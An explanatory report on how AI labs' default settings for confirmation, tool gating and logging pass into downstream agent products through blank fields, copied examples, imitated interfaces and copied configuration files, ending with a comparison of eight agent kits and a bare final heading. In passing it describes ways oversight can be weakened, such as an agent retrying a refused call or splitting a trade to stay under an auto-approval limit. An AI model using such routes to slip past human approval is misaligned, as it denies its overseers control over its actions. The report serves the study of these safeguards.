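# How AI platforms' safeguard defaults spread into the agent products built on them

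## What a safeguard default is and who can change it

An AI agent is a product in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through tools such as a browser, an email account or a shell (a program that runs typed commands). A company can sell an agent without building all of it. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, runs a service on which a developer creates an agent by writing a short file with a name, a model and a set of ready-made tools, including the shell. The file can also include a permission policy, but this field is optional. According to *Permission policies*, a page of Anthropic's developer documentation, if the field is left out, these tools run "automatically with no confirmation". A developer who wants a person to approve each shell command has to write that into the file.

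Anthropic makes the decision about shell commands for every developer who leaves the field blank. A default is the setting that applies when a developer or user specifies nothing, and a safeguard default determines whether a protective measure is on. The most widely shared safeguard defaults come from platforms, the companies that supply a model together with the interfaces, code libraries or hosted services on which other firms (downstream developers) build their own agents. Cloud and mobile companies have set comparable defaults for years, so there is some experience of what happens to customers who never change them.

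### Confirmation, tool gating and logging

A tool call is a model's structured request to run a named tool with given inputs. Confirmation pauses the agent before a tool call until a person approves or refuses it. Tool gating limits which tools, files or networks an agent can reach. Logging records the agent's prompts, tool calls, results and approvals, and the record of a single run is called a trace.

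When an agent is about to delete a folder of reports, confirmation stops the deletion if somebody is present, reads the request and understands it. Gating works with nobody present, because an agent without a shell cannot issue the command, but that agent also cannot do anything else that needs a shell. Logging lets the owner find out what the agent did and who approved it, but only after the reports are gone. A developer may have to set each of these separately. In Anthropic's service, for example, a permission policy governs when an enabled tool runs, but a developer who wants to remove the tool must disable it.

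A default differs from a fixed limit, which applies whatever the developer writes, and from an option, which has no effect until someone turns it on. One feature of Anthropic's service is an option that includes a fixed limit. Developers can let Anthropic's server decide whether to allow each tool call, but this applies only to toolsets for which they select it. Once they do, their own software cannot override a refusal.

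Product descriptions tend not to distinguish optional safeguards from default ones. A platform can truthfully advertise human approval even if every new agent on it starts with approval off. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026), a survey of 30 prominent agents, found that consumer products usually come with some protections built in. Platforms where customers build their own agents, such as Zapier, Salesforce and OpenAI's AgentKit, generally offer guardrails as optional modules and publish little about which are on by default.

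### The layers from lab to user

An agent product can have up to seven layers between the lab that trains the model and the person who uses the agent, and someone can set or change a safeguard at each layer.

| Layer | Who controls it | What others can change |
|---|---|---|
| The model's trained behaviour, e.g. a tendency to ask before deleting files | The lab, through training | Developers can steer it with written instructions; with a closed model they cannot inspect or undo the training |
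| API (the interface through which programs call the model) or hosted service | The platform | Developers can fill in the fields that the platform offers; fixed limits stay |
| SDK, or software development kit (a code library for using the platform) | The platform | Developers can override its settings in their own code |
| Agent framework (a library that supplies the loop in which a model calls tools and reads the results) | Its maintainers, often a third party | Developers can set its options, or edit the code if it is open source |
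| Product | The downstream developer | Customers can change the settings that the product shows them |
| Administrator's policy | The customer's organisation | Users can adjust what the administrator leaves open |
| User's settings | The person using the agent | The user answers confirmations and may pick a mode |

The model's trained behaviour is a tendency, whereas the other layers have settings that can be turned on or off. A model that usually asks before deleting something may sometimes fail to ask, while a permission check in a program's code runs on every call that passes through it. Some calls bypass these checks. Anthropic's permission policies, for example, do not cover custom tools, which run in the developer's own application, so a firm that writes its own tool for sending email also has to build the confirmation step.

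The layers also don't follow one order of precedence. Microsoft's *Tool Access Policies* govern an agent service for site reliability work (keeping online systems running). An administrator can write rules for all agents on the service that allow a tool, require the agent to ask first, or deny the tool. The author of a custom agent can also write rules for that agent, but the only rule available at that level is "allow", so the author can approve a tool in advance but cannot require the agent to ask first. If nobody writes a policy, the default comes from the service's run modes and connector settings.

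Docker, a company known for software that packages and runs applications, gives more weight to the user's choices. An agent's author can write a rule that the agent must ask before using a tool, but such rules are only advisory under Docker's documentation, and a mode that the user chooses can override them. An author who ships an agent with confirmations on therefore can't be sure they will stay on. If the user tells the agent during a session to ask before using a tool, it always asks.

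Downstream companies also set their own defaults. According to *Control what an agent can do*, Agenta's guide to its tool for building agents, a new agent starts on "Allow all", and each tool inherits that policy until somebody overrides it. By contrast, Staufer and colleagues report that when a customer creates a Breeze agent with HubSpot's marketing and sales software, the agent's actions require approval by default, but agents that start on an automatic trigger can work in the background without approval. Neither HubSpot nor the customer has a full view of the resulting agent, because HubSpot cannot foresee every use the customer will make of it and the customer cannot inspect the underlying OpenAI model.

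One company may set different defaults for the same tool. At the end of 2025, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent for the terminal, asked permission before it ran shell commands or edited files. According to Anthropic's *Configure permissions*, an organisation can distribute permission settings to all its developers, and individual developers can customise them. A plausible reason for the contrast with the hosted service is that somebody usually sits at the terminal, whereas a hosted agent may run unattended. A hosted session that pauses for approval waits indefinitely.

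### How many products depend on a few labs

The more products are built on a platform, the further its defaults can spread. Staufer and colleagues' Index provides the best available count of these products. They started with 95 candidates found through language-model searches. To qualify, an agent had to work with little supervision, pursue broad goals (in practice, make at least three tool calls on its own), have write access to a computer and handle varied tasks. It also needed some mark of importance, such as 10,000 searches or a developer worth at least $1 billion. Finally, it had to be a public, general-purpose product that a customer could use without software engineering, which excluded development frameworks.

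The 30 agents that passed were 12 chat applications, 5 browser agents and 13 enterprise systems for automating business tasks. Seven of the authors filled in 45 fields for each agent, 1,350 in all, and a second annotator reviewed every entry. They relied on public documents and demonstrations and ran no experiments. The companies had four weeks to send corrections, but only four of them made substantive comments. "None found" in the Index therefore means that the authors found no public evidence of a safeguard, though one may exist.

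Nearly all of the 30 agents rely on GPT, Claude or Gemini, the model families of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, though the paper gives no exact number. The exceptions are largely Chinese agents, according to the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*. In it, Staufer warns that a safety regression in one model could spread across hundreds of agents. The paper also notes that this concentration helps evaluators, who can focus on a handful of models. Twenty of the 30 support the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced for connecting models to outside tools, though vendors often promote their own connectors instead.

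A product can depend on a lab's model without using the defaults in that lab's SDK. The AI Agent Index's *Zapier Agents* entry lists models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as well as open-source ones, and its *Glean Agents* entry, which draws on a company white paper, points to the same three suppliers. Nine of the 30 agents in the Index let customers choose between suppliers. A firm that switches between models probably writes or borrows its own loop for calling tools. If so, no single lab's SDK determines when its agent asks for confirmation, though the agent still takes on each model's trained behaviour. The Index's figures therefore support a strong claim about shared models but only a weak one about shared settings for confirmation, gating or logging.

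Outsiders can rarely check what a product does with the parts it takes over. Of the 30 agents, 25 disclose no internal safety results, and for 23 the authors found no information on third-party testing. Only four have a published safety report on the agent itself rather than the underlying model: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. All four come from labs that train their own models rather than building on another company's.

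These counts describe the market on 31 December 2025. The AI Agent Index website still showed that edition in June 2026, and no newer count using the same criteria seems to exist. Since 24 of the 30 agents had launched or received a major update in 2024 or 2025, entries for individual products have probably gone out of date faster than the general finding of dependence.

### Why people keep defaults

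Research on choice offers three explanations for why people stay with a default they are free to change. Changing it takes effort, the default can look like a recommendation from whoever set it, and people who see it as the status quo tend to judge any alternative by what they would lose.

*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) is the leading meta-analysis of default effects. It pools 58 datasets from earlier studies, with 73,675 participants in total. Each dataset compares an opt-out arrangement, in which an option applies unless the person declines it, with an opt-in arrangement, in which the person must ask for it. Opt-out raised uptake by 0.68 standard deviations on average, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.53 to 0.83. In the datasets with a yes-or-no choice, that came to about 27 percentage points. The effect varied widely. Opt-out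 significantly raised uptake in 46 datasets, had no significant effect in ten and significantly lowered it in two. Chance differences between samples explain only about 2% of the variation.

Two trained coders also rated how strongly each study's design involved each of the three explanations. Effects were larger in studies that rated higher on implied recommendation or attachment to the present state, but not in those that rated higher on effort. Effort may still matter, because the ratings were approximate and few of the studies varied how hard it was to leave the default. Real policies do vary this. Chile, for example, once let people refuse organ donation by ticking a box when they renewed an identity card, but later required a notarised statement.

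Other work has lowered expectations of nudges, which change how a choice is presented without removing any options. In *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) reanalysed a larger body of nudge studies and found no evidence of an overall effect after correcting for positive results being more likely to be published. The evidence was inconclusive for interventions that alter the structure of a choice, the group that includes defaults. In *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022) shared the general doubt but named defaults as an exception. They based that exception on the 2019 meta-analysis, so it adds no independent support.

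Defaults very likely change what people end up with, but the size of the effect depends heavily on the setting. *A meta-analytic cognitive framework of nudge and sludge* (2023) estimated the effect at 0.58 standard deviations, although from only 14 observations and with an interval from 0.17 to 1.00. *Opt-in or Opt-out?* (Bucher-Koenen, Wallossek and Winter, 2026) found that the nationwide introduction of automatic enrolment for low-income employees in Germany's public pension system raised participation by 23 percentage points. The effect was weaker where incentives were low, the options were simple and opting out was easy.

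It is uncertain whether the finding applies to agent developers. The studies in the 2019 meta-analysis mostly concern purchases, health and the environment, and most participants were consumers, not programmers configuring a product for someone else. A programmer has more expertise, tests the product before selling it and can often change a permission policy with a few lines of text. The German evidence suggests that a default this easy to change should have a weaker effect. But a developer may well read a lab's setting as the lab's advice about its own model, and implied recommendation is one of the two explanations that the meta-analysis supports.

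Agent defaults also differ from pension defaults in how noticeable they are. A confirmation prompt that is on by default interrupts developers during their first test, which gives them a reason to look for a way to turn it off. If the prompt is off by default, they may never learn that the setting exists. If this is right, permissive defaults should last longer than protective ones, and the average effect of defaults on consumers would be a poor guide to either.

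## How a platform's setting reaches other companies' products

A platform's setting can reach another company's product in four ways. A developer may leave a field blank, so that the platform's value applies. A developer may paste in an example in which the platform has already filled the field. Another company may build a service with the same interface but set its own values. Developers also copy configuration files from one project to another. Only a blank field is certain to pass on the platform's default, because copied text contains whatever its author wrote, which may be the opposite of the default.

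### Fields left blank

In the hosted service described above, Anthropic's ready-made tools run without confirmation by default, while tools from MCP servers wait for approval. Anthropic chose the second default so that tools an MCP server's owner adds later don't start running in a customer's application unapproved. A developer who leaves both fields blank inherits both defaults.

Each tool call leaves an event in the service's records that names the policy behind the outcome, such as `always_allow`. None of the documented fields record whether the developer chose that policy or never thought about it, so an auditor reading the trace of a finished run would see the same entry in both cases.

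The tools an agent gets by default can depend on which field the developer leaves blank. According to Qoder's *Agent Tools*, a guide to coding agents that run in Qoder's cloud, an agent has no tools and can only converse if the developer omits the whole `tools` field. If the developer includes the standard toolset but omits the list of enabled tools, the agent gets all nine built-in tools, including the shell. An empty list has the same effect, though a developer could easily take it to mean "none".

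A developer on OpenAI's forum reported a similar surprise in a post titled *Response API*. The developer's program sent OpenAI a list of tools that could run without approval. When the list was empty, the developer expected every tool to need approval, but no approval requests arrived. This is one user's report, and OpenAI may have changed the behaviour since, but a platform's default can apparently override what a developer intended even when the developer filled in the field.

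When a developer leaves the field blank, the platform's later decisions can also affect the product. If the platform looks up its default each time an agent runs, a change to the default affects every product whose developer left the field blank. If it saves the value when the developer creates the agent, existing agents keep the old default. In Anthropic's service, even a developer's own correction applies only to sessions that start after it.

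### Copied examples

When a developer connects a model to an MCP server through the Responses API, OpenAI's main interface for building agents, OpenAI by default requests approval before it shares any data with that server. Each approval covers a single call. The `require_approval` field controls this behavior, but the quickstart at the top of OpenAI's guide sets it to "never" in seven versions of the example, ranging from a shell command to Ruby.

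OpenAI explains this choice. The quickstart connects to a public, read-only server that offers OpenAI's own documentation without a login, and OpenAI tells developers to use approvals when they share sensitive data. Further down, an example for Google Calendar also sets approvals to "never", but without an explanation. It passes along an access token for a Google account and asks what is on the calendar today. The listed calendar tools are read-only, so the agent could not move or delete appointments, but a calendar is private, and OpenAI lists access to sensitive data among the risks of such connections. OpenAI has deprecated this type of connector for models released after 1 September 2026, though the example remains for older ones.

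To see OpenAI's default at work, a developer has to change "never" to "always" in the quickstart example, as OpenAI suggests.

The mismatch probably exists because the demonstration is meant to work in one step. With approval on, the first request returns a question instead of an answer, and the developer's program has to send a second request with the decision. Anthropic's documentation has the same mismatch. MCP tools need approval by default, but the example that connects a server for GitHub, which hosts software projects, lets its tools run without confirmation.

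Other companies' documentation includes examples with "never" and examples with "always". LiteLLM's *Using your MCP*, which covers a gateway to many suppliers' models, uses "never" in its example. So do two examples in EmbeddedLLM's *API reference*, one of which includes an access token. The manual for a server that stores personal information also uses "never" in its *Responses API* chapter, in an example with the question "Where does my son live?" Nouswise's *Tools and MCP* uses "always" in an example that schedules a meeting, as does the course on OpenAI's platform from Hyperskill, a site that teaches programming.

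Six hand-picked examples can't establish which value is more common. They also don't show that the four permissive values came from OpenAI, since anyone writing a one-step demonstration has the same reason to skip the approval.

If OpenAI made its default stricter, the change would apply to products that leave the field blank, but not to those whose developers pasted in "never", because their code already sets a value. The pasted line also looks to OpenAI like a deliberate override. A platform that counted overrides to find out how many customers had rejected its safeguard would include people who had only copied its quickstart.

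### Imitated interfaces

A company that imitates a popular interface makes it easier for customers to bring their existing code. Qoder now describes its cloud agents in terms that match Anthropic's almost word for word. Its earlier documentation used a different format, which Qoder no longer supports.

| | Anthropic | Qoder, earlier format | Qoder, current format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in tools | `agent_toolset_20260401` | Separate entries, e.g. `bash_20250124` | `agent_toolset_20260401` |
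| Policies | `always_allow`, `always_ask`, `auto` | `allow`, `ask`, `deny` | `always_allow`, `always_ask`, `always_deny` |
| Event for a built-in tool call | `agent.tool_use` | `agent.message` with a pending action | `agent.tool_use` |
| How the client approves a call | `user.tool_confirmation` event | Separate "resolve" request | `user.tool_confirmation` event |
| Approval that nobody answers | Waits indefinitely | Lasts until the session's idle timeout | Does not time out |
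| Policy if the developer writes none | Allow for built-in tools, ask for MCP tools | Allow | Not stated |

Qoder and Anthropic are unlikely to have independently chosen the same toolset name ending in the same eight digits, even if both could have come up with a policy called "always ask". The digits are a version date, and Qoder tells its users to expect new ones as new versions of the tools appear. The new format brought Qoder closer to Anthropic in behaviour as well as vocabulary, which is further evidence against coincidence. An unanswered approval no longer expires, and one turn can now have several approvals pending instead of only one.

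The last row of the table matters most to a developer who moves an agent from Anthropic to Qoder. On Anthropic's service, an MCP tool with no written policy waits for approval. Qoder doesn't promise this in its current documentation, and its earlier default was to allow everything. A developer who relies on the familiar names could assume a protection that Qoder never offered.

Letta's *Permissions* describes another SDK for building agents, which shares the names `permissionMode`, `acceptEdits` and `canUseTool` with Anthropic's agent SDK. Letta's other permission modes have different names, including the default, "standard". In that mode, a tool call that needs approval goes to `canUseTool`, a function that the developer writes. Letta's first sample of the function denies calls to the shell tool and allows everything else without asking anyone. A developer who pastes it in will have the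 protective-sounding default but no confirmation step for most tools.

Llama Stack is the clearest case of a product copying a setting's name but not its default value. It is an open-source server that began at Meta and lets companies run agents on their own machines. One of its files defines a version of OpenAI's Responses API, and a programmer's comment at the top calls the file "literally a copy of the OpenAI responses API schema". In early October 2025, that file set `require_approval` to "never" when developers left it out, whereas OpenAI's documented default is to ask for approval.

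The project's history suggests how this came about. Llama Stack's schema had contained the field for some time, but the server did not act on it until a code change dated 30 September 2025. Before then the server could not ask for approval, so "never" described its behavior accurately. The change let the server ask but left the value at "never". The project's automated tests could not reveal the difference from OpenAI because they set the field to "always" before each run.

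A second flaw in the same code made the server request approval too often. When a developer supplied a list of tools that could skip approval, the code checked the wrong object and ignored the list, so every tool on that server needed approval. A developer who moved between OpenAI and Llama Stack could have seen too few approval requests or too many.

Llama Stack is now called OGX. In its announcement, OGX told users that the server's API had not changed and that they did not need to change their client code, so the permissive value probably did not change with the name. A later release may have changed it; PyPI (2026), the public index of Python packages, lists version 1.5.0 from October.

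OGX's front page, *Llama Stack*, advertises a "drop-in replacement for the OpenAI API". OGX also runs the test suite of Open Responses, a shared specification that OpenAI supports, on every proposed change to its code, and passes all six tests. These claims are about whether the same requests work, and they do not guarantee that a missing field has the same meaning. OGX's published list of known differences from OpenAI's interface includes web-search filters and missing tools but not the approval default. An earlier version of the list marks `require_approval` as resolved.

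OGX's own examples of MCP connections omit the approval field. OpenAI's service would pause such a request for approval, but a Llama Stack server with the October 2025 default would run it without pausing. A company that moved its agent from OpenAI's service to a Llama Stack server on its own machines could therefore lose the confirmation step without changing the code that describes its tools.

The chain may include more companies. Red Hat's *Overview of OGX* describes OGX as a part of OpenShift AI, Red Hat's product for running AI systems on a company's own infrastructure. A field that OpenAI designed can therefore pass through OGX and then Red Hat before a customer's developers use it, and its value could change at either step.

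The same term can also work differently in different products. In Agent Port's *Tool Approvals*, `require_approval` is one of a tool's possible modes, and every newly discovered tool starts in it. In Llama Stack, `require_approval` is a field that defaults to "never".

### Files copied between repositories

Coding agents read configuration files from the repository they work in (the folder of code and its history). These files can contain instructions for the model, definitions of specialised agents and, in some formats, permissions. They are ordinary files, so a developer can copy them from any public project.

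Madatha (2026), in *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents*, measured how often this happens in 10,008 public GitHub repositories. Madatha searched for recently active repositories with at least one relevant file, across four levels of popularity, and collected their configuration files for GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude. The collection also included workflow files, which automate tasks such as testing and releasing software. Madatha then used a hash function to give each file a fingerprint, so files with matching fingerprints have the same content.

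Of the roughly 30,581 files compared, 3,075 (10.1%) had an exact duplicate in another repository after an adjustment for forks, which are openly declared copies of a whole repository. Without the adjustment, the figure is 18.75%. About three quarters of the matching pairs involved two different organisations.

Madatha presents the 10.1% duplicate rate as a finding about agent configurations, but the comparison included 24,436 workflow files and only 6,145 agent files. The rate for agent files alone could be higher or lower. The method also doesn't show why two files match. One developer may have copied the other's file, or both may have used the same template or automatic generator.

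Only 31 of the 6,145 agent files, or 0.5%, declared explicit permissions, compared with a third of the workflow files. Madatha calls this result indicative, because the program that searched for permissions was fragile. The paper also gives inconsistent counts of the program's matches before Madatha removed the false ones. The agent files came from just 846 repositories, an average of about seven each, so they amount to fewer than 6,145 independent examples.

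Even if the true share were several times higher, most of these files would contain no permission settings. Someone who copies one gets another team's instructions to the model, but the agent's permissions still depend on the tool's default or on settings stored elsewhere. Copying these files therefore appears to spread few explicit safeguard settings for now. It may do more to spread agents whose authors never considered permissions.

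Copied settings could also stay in place for a long time. In Madatha's sample, 58% of agent files had never been changed, partly because the files were young, with a median age of four months. Adjusted for age, the typical agent file changed 0.4 times a month and the typical workflow file 0.6 times, a much smaller gap than in the raw counts. Madatha works for an IT services company and offers a tool for managing such files, so the study also serves as an argument for the tool.

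### How much a default can change

Coverage here means the share of products on a platform in which a given safeguard is on. If the platform ships the safeguard off and a share *i* of developers switch it on, coverage is *i*. If the platform ships it on and a share *o* switch it off, coverage is 1 − *o*. Changing the default from off to on therefore moves coverage by:

1 − *o* − *i*

Suppose that 15% of developers would switch confirmation on if it were off by default, and 30% would switch it off if it were on by default. All numbers in this example are illustrative. Coverage is then 15% under the permissive default and 70% under the protective one. The difference of 55 percentage points is about twice the average effect in the yes-or-no consumer studies described earlier.

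If *o* and *i* add up to 1, the default doesn't affect coverage. If they add up to more than 1, the protective default lowers coverage. That could happen if an irritating prompt led developers to switch off a safeguard they would otherwise have switched on themselves.

Many products have other companies between them and the platform. Imagine two such layers, for instance an agent framework and a hosting service built on it. Each layer keeps the value it receives with probability *k*, and otherwise picks its own value without regard to the one upstream. Both keep the platform's value with probability *k* × *k*, so a change in the platform's default moves coverage by:

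*k*² × (1 − *o* − *i*)

With *k* at 0.8, the 55 points shrink to about 35.

| Probability that each layer keeps the value (*k*) | Change in coverage after two layers |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 55 points |
| 0.9 | 45 points |
| 0.8 | 35 points |
| 0.5 | 14 points |

Using a single *k* means applying the same pass-through rate to protective and permissive values, which may be wrong. Layers may be more likely to drop a confirmation step than to add one. In that case, each layer needs its own *o* and *i*, and 1 − *o* − *i* replaces *k*. A layer that removes an upstream safeguard with probability 0.4 (*o*) and adds a missing one with probability 0.05 (*i*) passes on 55% of the effect. Two such layers pass on about 30%, which would reduce the original 55 points to about 17.

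The documented cases suggest what might raise or lower these quantities, but none gives a number for *o*, *i* or *k*. A quickstart that sets "never" raises *o*, since some developers will paste the code and switch the safeguard off. A copied interface with a different value, like Llama Stack's, lowers *k*. A framework that leaves the field blank when it calls the platform keeps *k* close to 1.

The formula also gives every product equal weight, regardless of how many users it has. A change that reached most small products but missed the largest one could therefore raise coverage a great deal while protecting few people.

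### Inheritance, imitation and coincidence

Mechanical inheritance happens when a developer leaves a field blank and the software fills in the platform's value. The developer doesn't have to admire the platform or even know what the value is. In norm-setting, other companies choose to adopt a platform's setting because they treat it as the standard. A lab that changed a default could predict the mechanical effect from its customers' configurations, but the effect on companies that only follow its example would be much harder to predict.

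The cases of imitation show that platforms set norms for names and structure, but the evidence that they set norms for safeguard values is weaker. Qoder's earlier default of "allow" matches Anthropic's for built-in tools, but "allow" is also the easiest choice for any company that wants its agents to work immediately. Llama Stack adopted OpenAI's field name but gave the field the opposite value.

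Products can also end up with similar option names without copying each other. OpenRouter's *Tool Approval & State Persistence* describes an option called `requireApproval`, which is close to OpenAI's name but is also an obvious name for a step that requires approval. Chat SDK's *Tool Approval* uses `needsApproval`, which a developer must set to true before a tool will pause, and Inkeep's *Tool approvals* uses the same name. One company may have copied the other, both may have picked a natural phrase, or the name may have come from a common source. Chat SDK's example imports its tool function from a separate code library, and any product built on that library could end up with the same name.

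Arbitrary details are better evidence of copying than sensible ones. The date in Qoder's toolset name is strong evidence because a second company would have no functional reason to choose it independently. Among safeguard values, an unusual combination would be stronger evidence than a plain "allow". If another company's service let the shell run freely but required approval for MCP tools, as Anthropic's does, coincidence would be less likely, particularly if the company also used Anthropic's names.

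Timing can also help, since version histories show who had a setting first. They sometimes contain an admission like the comment in Llama Stack's file. Timing is most useful when a platform changes a default. If companies that imitate its interface make the same change within weeks, while similar companies with their own interfaces do not, the platform's change is the likely cause. If both groups change together, they may be responding to the same incident or customer demand.

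All the evidence on these four routes comes from documents, code and one survey of repositories, and none of it comes from changing a default and observing what developers do. In an experiment, researchers could give randomly chosen groups of developers the same kit and task, with confirmation on by default for some and off for others, and then record the setting in each finished product. The group that starts with confirmation off would give *i*, and the group that starts with it on would give *o*. Half of each group should get a quickstart that leaves the field blank, and the other half one that sets it to "never". Comparing the halves would show how much of a protective default's effect remains when the quickstart overrides it.

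## What agent kits do by default before a tool runs

When the developer leaves the approval field blank, most agent kits run the tool at once. Some hold certain tools until the call is approved or rejected, and Anthropic's library refuses many calls if the developer hasn't set up a way to approve them.

### One confirmation from start to finish

Suppose a developer on Managed Agents, Anthropic's hosted service, has set the shell to `always_ask`, and the agent wants to install the software packages that a project needs. Anthropic documents the following sequence:

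1. The model requests the shell tool with the command `pip install -r requirements.txt`.
2. The server looks up the policy for that tool, finds `always_ask`, and marks the call "ask". The call appears in the session's stream of events with its own ID.
3. The session goes idle. It gives "requires_action" as the reason and lists the IDs of the calls that are holding it up.
4. The developer's program replies to each listed call with "allow" or "deny". A denial can include a message for the agent, for instance that it should create issues in the staging project and leave the production one alone.
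5. Once every listed call has an answer, the session resumes. Allowed tools run. For a denied tool, the agent receives a result that reports the refusal and includes the developer's message.

Because of that message, a refusal can redirect the agent as well as stop it. But nothing in the sequence prevents the agent from making much the same request again. Vercel's *Tool Approvals*, a guide to a similar feature in the web-hosting company's AI SDK, recommends instructing the model not to retry a refused call.

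The session waits for an answer with no time limit, but a call that belongs to a workflow run waits only until the run ends.

### Why the shell runs unasked and MCP tools wait

If the developer writes no policy, built-in tools default to `always_allow` and go straight from step 2 to execution, while MCP tools default to `always_ask` and pause. For a custom tool, the server passes the request to the developer's application, which decides whether to run the tool and sends back the result.

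Anthropic intends the MCP default to guard against tools that a server's owner adds later. For example, a server that could only search a company's documents might gain the ability to delete them. This is less of a problem with the built-in toolset, because new tools presumably come with a new version date that the developer has to choose.

Anthropic doesn't explain why it lets the built-in tools run, but the most likely reason is isolation. The hosted agent's shell runs in a container, a closed-off environment on a server, so a bad command there cannot damage the developer's computer. An MCP tool acts on an outside system, such as a GitHub project, which the container does not protect.

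This justifies only part of the default, since a container does not protect the files inside it. Anthropic offers an optional automatic check that refuses high-risk calls, and its own example of such a call is a command to delete a folder of reports in the agent's workspace. Under `always_allow`, that command runs. A container also does little to stop an agent from sending private data over the network, unless someone has restricted network access. The case for the default is strongest when the workspace holds only copies and the agent has no passwords or access tokens. Anthropic set the default without knowing whether those conditions hold for a given agent, which the developer does know.

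### The defaults in eight kits

In most kits, developers add confirmation to individual tools. In OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, a tool that cancels orders pauses because its definition includes `needsApproval: true`. The Python version of OpenAI's Agents SDK calls the field `needs_approval` and sets it to false by default. Google's *Get action confirmation for ADK Tools* describes a similar flag in its Agent Development Kit (ADK), and Google's *Tool* lists the flag as false by default in the Kotlin version. Vercel's kit also runs tools automatically unless the developer writes an approval rule.

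LangChain, a widely used agent framework, pauses an agent before a tool runs only if the developer adds a separate component and lists the tools to watch. According to LangChain's *HumanInTheLoopMiddleware*, any tool missing from the list is "auto-approved by default". Strands Agents, an open-source kit from Amazon Web Services, also needs an added component, but every tool then requires approval unless the developer exempts it, according to Strands Agents' *strands.vended_interventions.hitl.hitl*. If a developer later adds a tool and forgets to update the list, LangChain runs the tool without approval, while Strands waits for approval.

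CrewAI, another framework, has a flag called `human_input`, described in *Human Input on Execution*, that makes the agent consult the user before it delivers its final answer. The flag does not hold back tool calls, though a developer could easily think it does. In a post on CrewAI's forum, *Human verification before tool execution*, a user who had turned the flag on reported that the agent ran the tool first and asked afterwards.

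Microsoft's Agent Framework runs the developer's own functions automatically by default, according to Dev Leader's *Tool Approval and Human-in-the-Loop in Microsoft Agent Framework* (2026). Ravi Chaganti's *Human-in-the-loop with function approvals in Microsoft Agent Framework* gives the Python value as `never_require`. But Microsoft's *Using function tools with human in the loop approvals* recommends a stricter setting than the default. A comment in its sample code advises developers to use `always_require` in production, even though the sample tool only looks up the weather.

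Microsoft's other default applies to its harness, a ready-made set of agent parts that includes tools for reading and writing files. These tools require approval before every call, even to read a file (Microsoft, *Agent Harness*, 2026). In an earlier version of the Python code, all six tools ran without approval.

Anthropic's Agent SDK, which lets developers build on the same machinery as Claude Code, has the strictest default of the eight. Since version 2.1.302, an application starts in a mode called `default`, in which harmless calls, such as reading files in the working folder, run without approval. According to Anthropic, any call that needs approval fails unless it is approved by a written rule, a hook (a script that runs before each call) or a function that the developer supplies.

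Companies rarely date this kind of documentation. The last column below gives a version or date if there is one. Rows without either describe the documentation as it stood in early December 2026.

| Kit | Setting | If the developer omits it | Who receives the request | If nobody answers | Version or date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Agents SDK | `needsApproval` (JavaScript), `needs_approval` (Python) | Tool runs | The developer's program | Run stays paused; the program can save it and resume later | December 2026 |
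| Claude Agent SDK | `permissionMode` | Harmless calls run, others need approval | The developer's `canUseTool` function | Call fails if nothing can approve it | 2.1.302 or later |
| Google ADK | `require_confirmation` | Tool runs | A user or another system | Tool stays paused; no time limit stated | Experimental; Python from 1.14.0 |
| Microsoft Agent Framework, own functions | `approval_mode` (Python), `ApprovalRequiredAIFunction` (.NET) | Tool runs | The calling program, which must ask the user | Tool does not run | March 2026 |
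| Microsoft harness, file tools | `auto_approval_rules` (Python), `AutoApprovalRules` (.NET) | Every call asks | The calling program or sample console | Tool does not run | 29 June 2026 |
| LangChain | `interrupt_on` | Tool runs | The developer's program | Request stays pending | 1.4.6 or later |
| CrewAI | `human_input` | No request | The user, before the final answer only | Not stated | 1.15.11 |
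| Vercel AI SDK | `toolApproval` | Tool runs | The developer's program | Tool does not run | December 2026 |
| Strands | `HumanInTheLoop` | Tool runs | The developer's program, or a person at the terminal | Agent stays paused; an empty answer counts as refusal | December 2026 |

Seven of the eight kits run the developer's own tools unless the developer arranges a pause. None of them documents a case where a lack of response counts as approval. Most leave the request open, which is safe but can leave a task waiting for days. A program can set its own time limit. *Human-in-the-loop AI agent*, a sample from Temporal, whose software runs long-lasting processes, waits five minutes and then ends the task with a timeout result.

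A mistake in the developer's code can still make a pause ineffective. LangChain lets developers write a test that decides which calls need review, for example only payments above some amount. The test runs again when the agent resumes. LangChain's *Human-in-the-loop* warns that if the result is different, the tool runs and the agent ignores the reviewer's answer, even a rejection.

### Why libraries leave confirmation off

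None of these companies explains why its kit doesn't ask for approval by default, but the requirements of a pause suggest several reasons. The kit is a library that runs inside another program and has no screen of its own. That program may be a chat site with a user watching or an overnight job with no user present. Google tells developers whose program has no interface that they can send the question by email or through a chat application, but someone has to build that connection.

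The program also needs somewhere to store the unfinished task. LangChain's pause works only if the developer sets up a checkpointer, a component that saves the agent's state. Google's confirmation feature is still experimental and doesn't work with two of ADK's services for storing sessions, one of which uses a database. If confirmation were on by default, a beginner's ten-line program would stop at its first tool call, with no code to handle the confirmation request and perhaps nowhere to store it.

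A kit also has no way to determine what a developer's function does. It handles `get_weather` and `place_trade` the same way, so a default that required approval for both would mostly produce pointless prompts. Microsoft's two defaults fit this explanation. Microsoft wrote the harness's file tools and knows they can delete things, but it knows nothing about the functions developers bring. Anthropic's hosted service fits less well, because Anthropic also wrote its built-in tools but lets them run by default.

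These are good reasons not to ask, but they don't show that the tool should run, because a kit can also refuse the call. Anthropic's Agent SDK does this, and Docker offers a mode for unattended agents, `restricted`, that runs calls it classifies as safe and denies the rest without a prompt. A refusal, like a prompt, is hard to miss in the developer's first test, but the agent can do little until somebody writes rules for it. Anthropic's SDK also has a mode that approves nearly everything, `bypassPermissions`, and a developer in a hurry may choose that instead of listing the allowed tools. If many do, a strict default would protect fewer products than its wording suggests. No published figures show how many developers choose this mode.

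Strict defaults can also push developers towards exceptions that allow more than they seem to. Microsoft describes the harness's prompt before every file access as the safe default but concedes that it soon gets tedious, and it supplies a rule that approves reads. The same tutorial calls placing a trade "never safe" but offers a sample rule that approves any trade under $1,000. The rule checks one call at a time, so an agent could place a $5,000 order without a prompt by splitting it into six equal parts.

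### Who actually gives the answer

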